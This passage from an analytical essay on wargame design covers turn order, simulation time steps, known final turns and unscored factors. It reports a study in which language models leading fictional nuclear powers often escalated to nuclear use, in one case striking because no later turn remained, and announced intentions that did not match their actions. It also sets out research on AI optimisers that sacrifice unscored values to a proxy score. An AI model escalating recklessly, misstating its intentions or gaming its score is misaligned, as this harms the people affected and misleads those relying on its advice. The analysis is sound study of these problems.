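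Alme and Hvidsten (2022), in *To Learn or not to Learn*, disagree about when this becomes a problem. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, they distinguish a mode of experience, which belongs to the game, from a mode of reflection, which belongs to the debrief. They argue that factors teachers usually try to suppress during play are unproblematic and even desirable there, because students need them to enter fully into the experience. On this view, a cadet absorbed in winning is playing as he should, but his learning suffers if he keeps defending his victory in the debrief instead of examining it.

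There is some agreement here, since Frank's thesis also calls gamer mode a natural way for students to approach games. The dispute is over the value of the hours a student plays after switching to that mode. Larry's last turns could still have taught him something if a good instructor had asked him afterwards why point-hunting worked and what harm it would have done in a real battle. But those turns gave him no practice in commanding a battalion, and a discussion can't provide that practice.

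There is little evidence to settle the matter. Alme and Hvidsten rely on earlier research, their own experience running games, and interviews with students and professionals. Frank (2011) closely observed a few teams but had no comparison group that received only a debrief. In a review of research on educational wargaming, Bennerstedt and Sjöblom (2026) found that studies assess learning inconsistently and pay too little attention to debriefing. For teaching games, the sensible reading is that Alme and Hvidsten are right about moves that students can later recognise as tricks, while Frank is right about faults in the game that students mistake for facts about war.

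### What changes in a research game

The argument for fixing such problems in the debrief is much weaker for a research game, which has to produce a finding about a plan or a force. A debrief can change what players believe but not the course of play. If a reconnaissance troop destroys the artillery on turn six, every later move responds to a battle that could hardly have happened. Analysts can learn in the debrief why Blue attacked and mark the result as doubtful. To learn how the plan would have done otherwise, they must correct how the game represents the battalion and replay from turn six. Frank's practice of saving every turn on the computer would make that fairly easy.

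Frank's remedy also needs care when the game is for research. An umpire can explain that the battalion lacked protection, which keeps the players serious without affecting the finding. But forbidding the attack steers the result, which is the weakness Rubel found in free adjudication. An umpire who forbids it should at least record the ruling, so that readers of the report can tell which outcomes came from the players.

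Discouraging players from trying to win is a poor option, because a half-hearted Red is an easy test of a plan. The Australian Defence Force's *Rule Areas*, course notes for analysts who run wargames, mentions the milder measure of giving a player a mission without revealing the victory conditions, so that the hope of points does not distort his choices. This would have hidden the points that Larry chased in his last turn, but not the combat results table, and a player can count factors to complete a mission just as well as to score points.

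According to the same notes, study teams will use abbreviated rules outside their main areas of interest, since perfecting every rule would leave no time to play, but they should be honest with themselves about how far those rules may bias the results. An analyst can do part of this check on combat tables quickly by moving a point or two between the winning side's attacks and seeing whether the odds columns, and with them the result, change. Since Frank's winners never questioned their luck, the analyst should run this check on the successful plan before anyone else becomes attached to it.

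## Turn order and the length of a turn

The sequence of play, meaning the rules about who may act and when, determines which units get to fight and what the enemy can do before the combat table settles the result. In war both sides act all the time, but a designer has to divide that time between the players, and a plan can win because of how it is divided.

Perla and Markowitz (2009), in *Wargaming Strategic Linkage*, a study for the US Naval War College, describe two ways of handling time. Play can proceed in turns, which they call moves, or follow a clock that runs at, above or below real speed. They regard the two as essentially the same, because a move is one long tick of a clock. Either way, what a player can do in one tick should match what a real commander could do in that time.

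The fuel trucks on the road to the port were so effective largely because of a bad match of this kind. With daily turns, the halting rule lets each of the three truck companies delay the Red division by a day. Under the same rule, all three together would delay it by at most eighteen hours with six-hour turns, and at most three hours with one-hour turns.

### Moving while the enemy waits

In the simplest sequence, players alternate turns, and each moves and attacks with all his units before the other can act. A player can strip his quiet sectors of troops, bring them all to one place and attack before his opponent can move. A real defender would probably notice the columns on the roads within hours and start moving his own troops.

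Alternating turns also make coordination too easy. The player moves his units one at a time, and each gets a full turn's movement. If a turn represents a day and the game allows attacks during movement, one battalion can spend the whole day taking a bridge, and a second can then make a full day's march across it on the same day. Units also always arrive on time. If a real attack needed six battalions in position at dawn, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of getting there, all six would make it only 53 percent of the time.

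Designers can check how late real units run. *Historical Analysis for the Realistic Representation of Time in Combat Simulations* (2004) examines a sample of operations from 1940 to 1944 and from the 1991 ground war against Iraq for the times of key events, including orders at different levels, and for the problems that caused delays. It presents its work as exploratory and offers the results as a "sanity check" on the pace of simulated battles.

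Some games decide the order of play by dice. Under *2.0 Sequence of Play*, from the rules of a hobby series, both players roll two dice at the start of each turn, and the higher roll chooses whether to go first or second. A player who went second last turn and wins the roll can go first and move his whole army twice while the enemy's main force stands still. Since the players re-roll ties, he has an even chance of winning. Rolling for the order removes the false certainty about exactly when the enemy will act, but it introduces the double move, which is also unrealistic. A shrewd player will keep his reserves ready for a double move, which a real commander could not do because he never gets one.

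### One crossing, several answers

Suppose an attacker needs a day to cross open ground in front of a defender's gun, and each shot has a 20 percent chance of destroying the attacker. The defender can fire only in his own turn. If turns last 24 hours, the attacker makes the whole crossing in one turn, before the defender can fire.

If the day is instead divided into four six-hour impulses, the attacker covers a quarter of the distance in each. The defender fires after each of the first three impulses, and the attacker is across after the fourth. The attacker's chance of surviving all three shots is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent.

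Suppose there is also a covered route that gets the attacker to the same place 75 percent of the time. The open ground is better under daily turns, where it works 100 percent of the time, but much worse under impulses. An adviser would therefore recommend opposite plans for the same ground, gun and troops, depending on how the game divides time.

The impulses are closer to the truth but still flatter the attacker. If six hours of fire destroys it 20 percent of the time, a full day of steady fire leaves it a survival chance of 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. A game with turns of T hours always spares it one turn's worth of fire, the last, so its chance of survival is

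0.8^((24 − T)/6),

provided the designer also adjusts the chance per shot to the length of the turn.

| Length of turn | Shots taken | Chance per shot | Attacker survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0 | 59% | 100% |
| 12 hours | 1 | 36% | 64% |
| 6 hours | 3 | 20% | 51% |
| 1 hour | 23 | 3.7% | 43% |
| Steady fire | n/a | n/a | 41% |

The artifact term defined in the first section, on a scale of 0 to 100, is 59 points for the open route with daily turns and 10 with six-hour turns. A designer who shortens the turn to an hour but leaves the chance per shot at 20 percent introduces the opposite error, because the attacker then survives 23 shots less than 1 percent of the time.

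The right turn length depends on how quickly the enemy can respond, which differs between a tank battle and a naval campaign. If the defender needed a day to notice the crossing and bring up his gun, the 24-hour turn would represent the crossing well. Replaying a plan with a different turn length is therefore an easy way to test it.

### What the remedies cost

Impulses stop a player from moving his whole force at once. PG-HQ, a website about the hobby game Panzer Grenadier, describes a version in which the players roll for initiative and the winner takes the first action segment, activating one unit, one stack of units, or a leader with troops under him. But where the players alternate segments, the player with more groups can exploit the difference. If Blue has twelve groups and Red has five, Blue can move supply units until Red has used all five, then make his real attack with seven groups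 while Red can't respond. Blue gains by splitting his army into small groups, so it matters to him, as it did to the factor-counters, how the publisher divided the strength among the counters.

Reaction phases let the waiting player act during his opponent's turn, usually by firing at units that come into view or moving a reserve. In the crossing example, one reaction shot in a 24-hour turn cuts the attacker's chance of survival from 100 to 80 percent. This is more realistic, but it is still higher than the 75 percent on the covered route, so the advice is still wrong. If the rules allow the defender only one shot, the attacker can send a truck across first to draw it. Reactions can also be unrealistically fast, because a player who sees the whole map may respond at once to something his headquarters would have learned about only that evening.

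With simultaneous orders, both sides write down their moves in secret and an umpire works out what happens, so neither side gains an advantage by moving first. Perla and Markowitz recommend a related method they call closed planning with open adjudication. The sides plan separately and then meet to agree on the outcome, and the game's controllers intervene mainly when the players can't agree. This requires fewer staff, but it gives a persuasive player some influence over the result. Written orders can also become outdated during the turn. A battalion ordered to attack a village will attack it even if the enemy left early in the turn, although a real battalion commander would have checked first.

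This gets worse as turns get longer. Perla and Markowitz retell a story they heard from Major General Link of the US Air Force, who had played in a large computer-driven game. One evening the air players told the controllers to keep bombing the enemy in certain places. Overnight the controllers advanced the game by several weeks, during which the enemy completely changed its line of advance on the friendly capital. When Link asked what his aircraft had been doing all that time, the controllers said they had followed orders and kept bombing the same positions, which were now empty.

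Short turns avoid this but make the game take longer to play. In an example from the same study, a game that covers 90 days of war and needs at least an hour of play for each day takes at least 90 hours. Some designers save time by varying the length of the turn during the game. In Jutland, a 1967 board game about the First World War at sea, turns last hours while the fleets search for each other and minutes once they meet. This gives the fighting more detail, but players can sometimes infer from a change of scale that contact is coming, as the officer in NAVTAG did to decide when to switch on his radars.

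Continuous play, as in commercial computer games, removes turns but rewards whoever can work the interface fastest. Several organisations also told Perla and Markowitz in interviews that players who sit at the computer themselves tend to start playing to "win the game" and exploiting its artificialities. Commander Peter Pellegrino, whose reply they print, thinks it wrong to blame the players, since it is the designer's job to connect winning with the game's purpose. On turn order, at least, he is surely right, because a player can't be expected to forget that the enemy is unable to move. Perla and Markowitz advise against a continuous clock for most large seminar games and prefer moves, with the events inside each move played in the order they would happen.

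### Time steps in computer models

Many combat simulations have no players but still have turns, because the program advances the battle by a fixed time step, updates every unit and repeats. Hillestad, Owen and Blumenthal (1993), in *Experiments in Variable-Resolution Combat Modeling*, measured the effect of the time step in a battle much like the crossing, where 99 tanks attack 33 over flat ground. The defenders' guns reach about a kilometre further, so they can hit the attackers without being hit while the attackers are between four and three kilometres away.

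The researchers ran each battle 30 times in a detailed model that tracked every tank and shell. When the attackers moved at 30 kilometres an hour, the defenders always won. The attackers were strung out over a kilometre, so they needed four minutes to get everyone through the danger zone. In that time 33 defending tanks firing six shots a minute would fire 792 shots, and with an average kill chance of one in eight they would destroy 99 tanks, the entire attacking force. At 45 kilometres an hour the same calculation gives 66 kills, which leaves 33 attackers against 33 defenders. In the model the defenders won 24 of the 30 battles at that speed, with heavy losses, and at higher speeds the attackers had the advantage.

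Hillestad and colleagues then rebuilt the battle as a spreadsheet with fixed time steps and tested five step lengths at each of five speeds. Step length made no difference at the extreme speeds, but at the speeds in between it changed the outcome dramatically, and long steps favoured the attacker. The spreadsheet moves the tanks first and calculates the firing from the range at the end of the step. With a one-minute step, for example, a company that starts 3.7 kilometres away and advances at 45 kilometres an hour ends 2.95 kilometres away. The model then calculates a full minute of firing, though the company was out of range for 56 of the 60 seconds.

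Grouping the tanks had a similar effect. When the spreadsheet treated the attackers as one regiment, all 99 tanks came into range at the same instant, which was more coordination than anyone had intended. At the higher speeds, they did better as one regiment than as nine companies. With battalion-sized groups, the researchers could correct for this by letting only 75 percent of each attacking battalion fire, but they found that figure by trial and error and thought it would probably differ in other battles.

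The order in which a program updates the two sides can matter just as much. Suppose ten Blue tanks fight ten identical Red ones, and each tank destroys half an enemy tank per step. If the program calculates both sides' losses from their strength at the start of the step, the fight is even. If it calculates Blue's fire first and removes the dead before Red shoots, Red fires back with five tanks instead of ten, and Blue wins in three steps with about seven tanks left. If the steps are ten times shorter, with a tenth of the kills in each, Blue still wins, with about two tanks left. A program that tries thousands of plans could learn from this that Blue should always accept an even fight.

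Calculating both sides' losses together removes Blue's advantage but adds a smaller fault, because tanks destroyed early in a step keep firing until it ends. Hillestad and colleagues warn that a long step can exaggerate losses in this way.

Fixed time steps can also make a program miss events that happen between steps. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres in a one-minute step. If it flies straight over a radar with a range of five kilometres, it is in view for only ten of those kilometres, so the program fails to detect it in one flight out of three. A faster aircraft is more likely to go undetected. Al Rowaei, Buss and Leiberman (2011), in *The Effects of Time Advance Mechanism on Simple Agent Behaviors*, found that time steps made detection less accurate and could also stop simulated agents from reaching their destinations.

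The alternative is to jump from event to event. If a target starts at position x relative to the radar and moves with constant velocity v, it comes into view at the first time t when

|x + vt| = R,

where R is the radar's range. The program solves for t and goes straight there, so nothing can pass unseen. Buss and Sánchez (2005), in *Simple Movement and Detection in Discrete Event Simulation*, explain how to model simple movement and sensing by events, and say that modellers often use time steps because they mistakenly think this infeasible. According to Matsopoulos (2007), in a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, most combat simulations built from individual agents use time steps despite their known disadvantages.

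Alrowaie (2011), in *The effect of time-advance mechanism in modeling and simulation*, compared the two methods in models of queues, combat and human behaviour. He found that the choice of method can change a model's recommendations, and that modellers often cannot see the risks of time steps. Buss was an author, adviser or reader of all four of these works, so they are not independent evidence for the event method, but the RAND tank experiment separately showed the same danger. The event method also has limits. The equation is easy because the target flies straight at a steady speed. For a target that follows a winding path through hills, the modeller must either simplify the path or do much more work. Events that happen at the same instant also still need an order.

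### Programs that act faster than people

A simulation can give its soldiers unrealistically fast reactions. In the first runs of the tank model, every gunner knew the instant an enemy tank was dead and switched to a live one. Hillestad and colleagues then made both sides take ten seconds to notice. At 45 kilometres an hour, the defenders went from usually winning to usually losing, because they wasted shots on wrecks during the few minutes when only they could fire. A plan to hold that line with 33 tanks depends on gunners who never waste shots on wrecks, and a planner could not have learned this from the original score.

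When a program plays against people, its speed can decide the match. The best-known dispute over this concerned AlphaStar, a program by the AI company DeepMind that beat two professional StarCraft II players in matches shown in January 2019. Players of this strategy game make hundreds of clicks and keystrokes a minute, and DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged fewer than its opponents. Critics answered that, despite this average, AlphaStar acted in short bursts during fights that were faster and more precise than a human could manage.

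The arithmetic supports the critics' general point. A program that averages 200 actions a minute over a ten-minute game could make 1,000 of them in the one minute that decides it and still average 111 in the other nine. DeepMind's later version, from the same year, had a tighter limit on actions within any few seconds and saw the map through a camera view, as a person does. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, describe AlphaStar as playing under the same kind of constraints as humans. A rate limit removes the bursts, but it doesn't make each click less accurate, and the limit is an arbitrary number of actions that a program can learn to use up exactly when it matters.

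Whether such speed is an artifact depends on who will carry out the plan. Goecks and colleagues also describe the AlphaDogfight trial, in which a program flying a simulated F-16 beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0, and they credit it with manoeuvring that may be more precise than a human's. That precision is a real advantage if a program will fly the real aircraft and its sensors work as well as they did in the simulator. But if the program's tactics go into a manual for human pilots, they may fail the first time they require a faster reaction than any pilot has.

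Wargamers have also considered using programs as subordinate commanders. Colonel Matthew Caffrey of the US Air Force Research Laboratory told Perla and Markowitz that such programs could carry out players' orders almost instantly, which would make much shorter turns practical and let a game run through the night. Using them would also remove the delays and misunderstandings that slow real subordinates. An attempt to link a fast headquarters simulation to a slower one of individual units had the opposite problem, because the programmers found it very hard to convey a commander's intent in a form the units could act on sensibly.

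### Global 21

The US Naval War College met several of these problems at once in Global 21, a game for the Pacific Fleet with more than 700 participants and nine 20-hour days. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk describe how detailed simulation conflicted with playing in moves. In the college's traditional games, players write orders and controllers acting as their subordinates carry them out. Experts then judge the fighting, usually overnight, before the next move begins. For Global 21 the college added simulation tools called Virtual Wizard to help determine which ships on each side found and tracked the other's. The tools needed precise positions, courses, speeds and times, and people had to make tactical decisions while the simulation ran. Orders written for a whole move don't include that much detail.

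The organisers therefore appointed a few players as Battle Watch officers, who followed the fighting minute by minute and made tactical decisions within the players' orders. In Link's game, a Battle Watch officer would have noticed that the enemy had gone. But a quick-witted officer can make a poor plan succeed, and the plan may then seem better than it was. Several analysts had to work out which decisions came from the Battle Watch and which from the commanders and their staffs.

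Compton and colleagues also worry that the tools will shape the game. If a model takes an hour to run, designers may be tempted to build the turns around that hour, and they may have to rewrite the players' decisions in whatever format the software accepts. A turn length chosen to suit a computer has no connection with how fast the enemy can respond, which decided the crossing. A detailed simulation also requires model operators, specialists who can tell whether an output makes sense, secure computers and space. Compton and colleagues think it is justified only where a game's questions depend on outcomes that human umpires cannot credibly produce, such as which sensor detects which ship. Sampson directed the game, Mroszczyk was its lead analyst, and Compton chairs the college's wargaming department, so none of them is an outside judge. They describe no parallel run under the old method. Their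 account is therefore good evidence of what the simulation required, but weaker evidence of how much it improved the results.

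## A known final turn

A wargame played in turns has a last turn, and the players usually know which one it is. Units that survive it have nothing left to do, whereas in a real campaign they would have to hold the ground they had taken, meet the counter-attack and perhaps fight on for another year.

A known final turn is one of three reasons Rubel gives for why players are more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake. The simplest reason is that nobody dies in a game. Players who command at a high level may also have no subordinates to protest when they put a unit in needless danger. Rubel recalls that Blue players in Cold War games often lost their amphibious groups, the ships that carry a landing force, because they left them in exposed positions, which real captains would have complained about. Finally, every game has a defined end point or set of victory conditions, so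 players have no "tomorrow" to provide for after the last move.

The control staff can play the missing subordinates, and a good briefing may persuade players to take losses more seriously. Neither measure makes the scoring account for what happens after the final turn, so a program that feels no excitement would still spend its last units as freely as an excited officer. Rubel asks designers to structure their games to limit players' aggressiveness, but he does not say how.

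### Why a reserve is free on the last turn

In an invented example, Blue begins the last turn with ten brigades in reserve. Committing a brigade always uses it up and gains 1.2 points on average. If the game counts only these points, an unused brigade is worth nothing, so Blue commits all ten and scores an average of 12.

Now suppose the designer adds a terminal value, which credits a side at the end of the game for what it still has, and sets it at 2 points per surviving brigade. Committing all ten brigades still earns 12 points but forfeits 20, a net loss of 8, so Blue should keep them all, even though the brigades, the enemy and the ground are unchanged. If a brigade really is worth 2 points after the battle, the first version scores the all-out attack at 12 when its merit, measured against holding back, is −8, so the artifact term is 20.

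The effect on earlier turns can be found by backward induction, which means working out the best choice on the last turn first and then stepping back one turn at a time. Suppose each turn offers each brigade one chance to attack. Three times in four it is an ordinary chance worth 1.2 points, and one time in four it is a good one worth 3. Let K(n) be the value of keeping a brigade when n turns are still to come, so that K(0) is the terminal value. A player should attack when the chance on offer is worth more than keeping the brigade, which gives

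K(n) = ¼ max(3, K(n−1)) + ¾ max(1.2, K(n−1)).

| Turns still to come | Value of keeping a brigade, no terminal value | Value of keeping a brigade, terminal value 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.24 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 2.44 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |

Without a terminal value, the player turns down ordinary chances on every turn but the last, because waiting for a good one is worth more than 1.2 points. His play looks patient until the last turn, when he takes any chance and commits whatever he has left. The end of the game also affects earlier turns, though less strongly. A middling chance of 1.8 points would be worth taking with one turn to come but not with two.

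Threats lose their force in a similar way. A side that fears retaliation next turn may hold back, but nobody can retaliate after the last turn. If both sides expect an all-out attack on the last turn regardless, neither gains by holding back on the turn before, and the same reasoning applies to the turn before that. Game theorists know this unravelling from the prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. In that game, each side does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Few people reason back to the first turn, so in practice the effect is usually strongest near the end.

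Chess programmers call a related problem the horizon effect. A program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead may make pointless delaying moves because they push an unavoidable loss just beyond the point where the search stops. The loss still comes in chess because the game continues, but a wargame ends at its final turn, so the loss never occurs and nobody sees the mistake.

Some real situations do have a known end. If an armistice will freeze the front line at noon, a commander may have good reason to seize a hill at eleven. But his brigades still matter at one o'clock, because armistices can fail and the enemy will assess the forces he has left.

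The last turn of a game offers the same opportunity without those risks. In Frank's 2011 study, Larry, the cadet who had lost his artillery, used the last turn to chase points on the map and won a minor victory. But he had already stopped believing in the game, so his case doesn't show how much knowing when the game would end influenced him. Researchers could test this by giving every team the same points and telling half of them that their surviving units would fight another battle the next morning.

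### Nuclear crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) varied the horizon (the last moment whose consequences a game counts), but he changed other things at the same time. He had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

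On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Payne gave each action a number, such as 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a first tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. He showed the models only the verbal descriptions, to stop them from optimising the numbers. Before choosing, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention, which did not have to match its action.

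The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points ended the game at once. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces, and if both used tactical nuclear weapons, each lost about 23 percent of its conventional strength that turn. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that raised it by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

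Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline after 12, 15 or 20 turns, when the side with more territory won.

Nuclear use was common in both sets. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent) and strategic nuclear threats in 76 percent. The one game without tactical use was GPT-5.2 against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* repeats both percentages, which include any game where at least one side reached that level. Counted by side, 32 of 42 (76 percent) reached the level Payne labels tactical use.

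Payne's category of tactical use covers every action numbered 450 or higher, including two that are only threats, at 850 and 950. A side that went straight from conventional war to threatening cities would therefore count as having used a nuclear weapon. In three of GPT-5.2's eight deadline games, the highest action it reached was one of these threats. It may have used weapons earlier in those games, but the summary figures do not show whether it did.

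The deadline changed one model's behaviour a great deal and the others' rather little.

| | Open-ended games | Deadline games |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 21.6 turns | 11.1 turns |
| GPT-5.2, average action | 78 | 200 |
| Claude, average action | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini, average action | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2, wins and losses | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Claude, wins and losses | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| Gemini, wins and losses | 1–3 | 3–5 |

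GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical use in one of its six open-ended appearances (counting both sides of its game against itself) and in all eight deadline games. The other models had learned to expect restraint from it. In a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled threats as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

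### How much the deadline explains

The clearest case of a horizon effect came in a contest over mineral deposits. Under the scenario's rules, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win the entire concession. On turn 15, GPT-5.2 was behind Claude and reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover". It ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won. The strike's drawbacks, worn-down forces and an enemy free to strike back, could have mattered only if the game had continued past turn 15. The game doesn't score cities or lives on any turn.

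The rest of the tournament fits this explanation less well. Half of the deadline games ended in a knockout more than two turns before the deadline. All three strategic nuclear wars happened in deadline games, but two came on turns 4 and 5 of a scenario with a 15-turn limit, much too early for a last-turn gamble. In that scenario, each side was told that its enemy was preparing a nuclear strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Those premises were a reason to attack early whether or not the game had a final turn.

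Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. He thinks timing is the likelier cause, because the models behaved consistently across scenarios. But the scenarios differed in more than their deadlines. In one deadline scenario, defeat would bring the imprisonment or execution of the country's leaders, and players were told that "all options must be considered". The open-ended scenarios mentioned allies and rivals who would draw conclusions from the outcome, which reminds a player that the world will continue after the crisis.

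The best evidence for Payne's view is a remark in his appendix that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in earlier rounds without enforced deadlines, even when told that survival required a pre-emptive strike. Those rounds are close to the comparison the experiment needs, because they use the same text without a real deadline. But he doesn't say how many such games there were, and his list of open-ended scenarios does not include the one with that text.

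The sample is also small. GPT-5.2 lost six games, including all four of its open-ended ones. If a deadline made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance of all four being among its six losses. Weaker opponents don't fully explain the pattern, since against Claude it lost all three open-ended games and won all three with a deadline. But the 3% figure is for one model out of three, picked out after the results were in. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the study had not been peer-reviewed. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that the scenarios were too extreme to extrapolate to the real world, and that stronger versions of the models might have behaved differently.

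Payne suspects that OpenAI's safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that a deadline can overcome, though he says he cannot prove this from outside the company. League and Dawson (2026) also ran a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states, and in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* they argue that nobody yet knows the source of such escalation. A cleaner test would use the method of Jensen and colleagues, who change a sentence or two of a scenario and keep the rest the same. Payne's mineral contest could be run many times in each of four versions, with and without an enforced deadline and with and without a threat to the regime.

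Accidents also complicate the count of strategic wars. GPT-5.2 never chose one. It chose an action at 725 in one game and 950 in the other, and the accident rule raised both to 1,000. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that both games ended at once, with no later turn to show what GPT-5.2 would have done on learning that the war was unintended. In a real crisis, the hours after an accidental launch would matter most. The models' record is not encouraging, since 18 of the 21 games had at least one accident and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

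The models also knew that the open-ended games would stop after 40 turns, although Payne describes them as games in which there was always another turn. In one game that lasted all 40 turns, Claude described its position as catastrophic. On the last turn it announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, but instead threatened to destroy the enemy's cities. This is only one move, but it is what would be expected of a player who knows there is no next turn.

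Payne concludes that safety tests of a model should use different time limits. The same applies to a staff that consults a model as an adviser. If its exercises have no deadline, the model may seem cautious in them and then give reckless advice in a crisis with an ultimatum. If its exercises always stop on a known turn, the model may give reckless advice that would have backfired in a longer exercise. Some response to a deadline is sensible, since ultimatums and expiring permits exist. A designer can keep the deadline but remove the artifact by letting play continue after it. If the mineral contest had awarded the concession after turn 15 and gone on to turn 20, GPT-5.2 would have had to consider Claude's reply.

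### Remedies and how players get round them

Payne did not try to remove the last turn, so the case for each remedy rests on reasoning from examples like the ten brigades.

One approach is to make the end uncertain, but this makes players reckless from the beginning if the expected game is short. Suppose the game has no terminal value and has a fixed probability of ending after each turn. In the example with ordinary and good chances, a 10 percent risk of ending makes a kept brigade worth about 2.08 points, so the player holds out for good chances throughout and never reaches a turn when he can safely commit everything. If the risk is 30 percent, a kept brigade is worth only about 1.16 points, less than an ordinary attack, so he attacks even on ordinary chances from the first turn.

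Fixing the final turn in advance but keeping it secret avoids this, but players can often guess it because they know when the hall closes and when their flights leave. A program that plays the same exercise thousands of times will learn how long it tends to last. A game with a random ending still needs a latest possible turn, because the staff can't stay indefinitely, and players can use backward induction from that turn. A random ending can also stop a game halfway through a sound plan that needed three more days, and the plan then looks like a failure in the report.

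A terminal value works without secrecy, but it has to be set accurately. In the original example, a credit of 1.1 points per brigade leads Blue to commit all ten and a credit of 1.3 leads it to commit none, so the designer's guess decides the battle. A credit that shrinks as the reserve grows is less sensitive to small errors. If the first brigade kept is worth 4 points, the next 3, then 2, then 1 and the rest nothing, Blue does best by keeping three and committing seven, which scores 17.4 points compared with 12 for committing all ten.

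Players can also exploit the credit a game gives for what each side holds at the end. If every surviving brigade counts equally, Blue will keep its weakest, even those too shattered to fight the next day. If the designer gives credit for strength instead, a player who is ahead may pull his troops out of the line before the end to preserve them, and a staff may conclude that his plan keeps losses low. If ground held earns credit, players may rush light units on the last turn into empty villages they could never defend. A fair terminal value would equal what each side could achieve with its remaining forces if the war went on, so the designer must already have a view of how the next battle would go.

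Organisers can run a follow-on game instead of relying on that opinion. The surviving units start the second game where they finished the first, so a brigade wasted in the first is unavailable in the second. A second game takes more time and staff, and it only postpones the problem because it also has a last turn. Players may also hold back resources in the first game to be strong in the second, which spoils the first as a test of a plan. If other people will play the second game, the first team has little reason to care what it leaves them. If organisers announce follow-on games but seldom hold them, experienced players will stop expecting them.

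A follow-on game makes players face the consequences of wasting a reserve, but it also carries over every false result from the first game. If an impossible strike destroyed Red's artillery on turn six, Red begins the second game without it. Rubel, discussing strategic games that supply the background for later operational ones, says that the scenarios, forces and players' assumptions must be consistent, and that analysts must find the artifacts of the first game before they affect decisions in the next.

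For a single exercise, the easiest useful measure is probably to stop scoring on the announced turn but play two or three more turns, in which Red attacks with whatever it has left. The organisers should not announce the extra turns beforehand, and the surprise will work only once on the same players. Players who used up their last brigade to reach the target score will have to face Red's counter-attack without one.

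## Factors the model leaves out

If a wargame gives surviving forces no terminal value, a player can sacrifice a brigade on the last turn without penalty. Harm that the game never scores goes unpenalized on every turn. Suppose the game about the port scores Blue only on how quickly he takes it. Blue can then shell the town around the docks, use up the fuel his army needs next week, and march across a neutral neighbour without asking. Each of these saves a few hours and loses him no points, so a plan that spares the town will look worse in the report than one that flattens it.

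The same is true of public support at home, the law of war and the risk of nuclear escalation. If the score leaves them out, a player who wants the highest score has no reason to limit the loss of support, the violations of law or the nuclear risk.

### Left out, assumed or undercounted

Some factors are missing altogether. A game with no civilians on the map can't record that any of them died.

Designers include other factors in the scenario but fix them by assumption, so no player can change them. For example, a briefing may state that an ally lets Blue's aircraft use its airfields throughout the war. Blue can then keep using the airfields even after flying raids that would make a real ally withdraw its permission the next morning. Umpires make similar assumptions during play, and Rubel, in the essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint, calls this a "hand wave". Umpires may skip the detailed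 logistics, or let a brigade of US Marines join up at sea with equipment stored on ships, although nobody has shown that it can. Rubel accepts hand waves in games about future forces, provided the umpires keep track of their assumptions so that analysts can allow for them.

A game can also count a factor so crudely that, past some point, further harm carries no extra penalty. Suppose Blue loses 2 points for each village he destroys, up to a maximum of 10, and destroying a village saves time worth 3 points. He will destroy every village he comes to. Raising the penalty to 4 points per village doesn't fix this if the maximum stays at 10. Destroying one, two or three villages now lowers his score, but destroying four loses 10 points and gains 12, and each village after that gains another 3.

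### What optimisation does to the neglected factors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind for an AI system that pursues a score someone gave it. In their model, L attributes s₁, …, s_L describe the world, and the person's utility U(s) rises with each one. Because resources are limited, only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once C(s) = 0, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute k has a minimum value bₖ. The score rewards only some of the attributes.

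If the system keeps improving its score until it settles at a final state s\*, then

s\*ₖ = bₖ

for every attribute k that the score omits. The proof takes one step. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and score more, so it would not have settled yet.

In an invented example, a staff values ground gained (G), protection of civilians (P) and protection of an ally's bases (B) equally, so U = G + P + B, but the game scores only G. All three draw on the same aircraft, engineers and hours, and each further point takes more of these than the one before, so G² + P² + B² cannot exceed 99.

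| Plan | Ground gained (the score) | Civilians protected | Bases protected | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 9.95 | 0 | 0 | 9.95 |

Early on, the score is a good guide, because going from plan 1 to plan 2 gains six points of ground and loses four of protection. Going from plan 3 to plan 4, however, gains less than one point of ground and loses the last six points of protection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in their example of a website that ranks posts, which has four attributes. Whichever two attributes the score included, the real value eventually fell.

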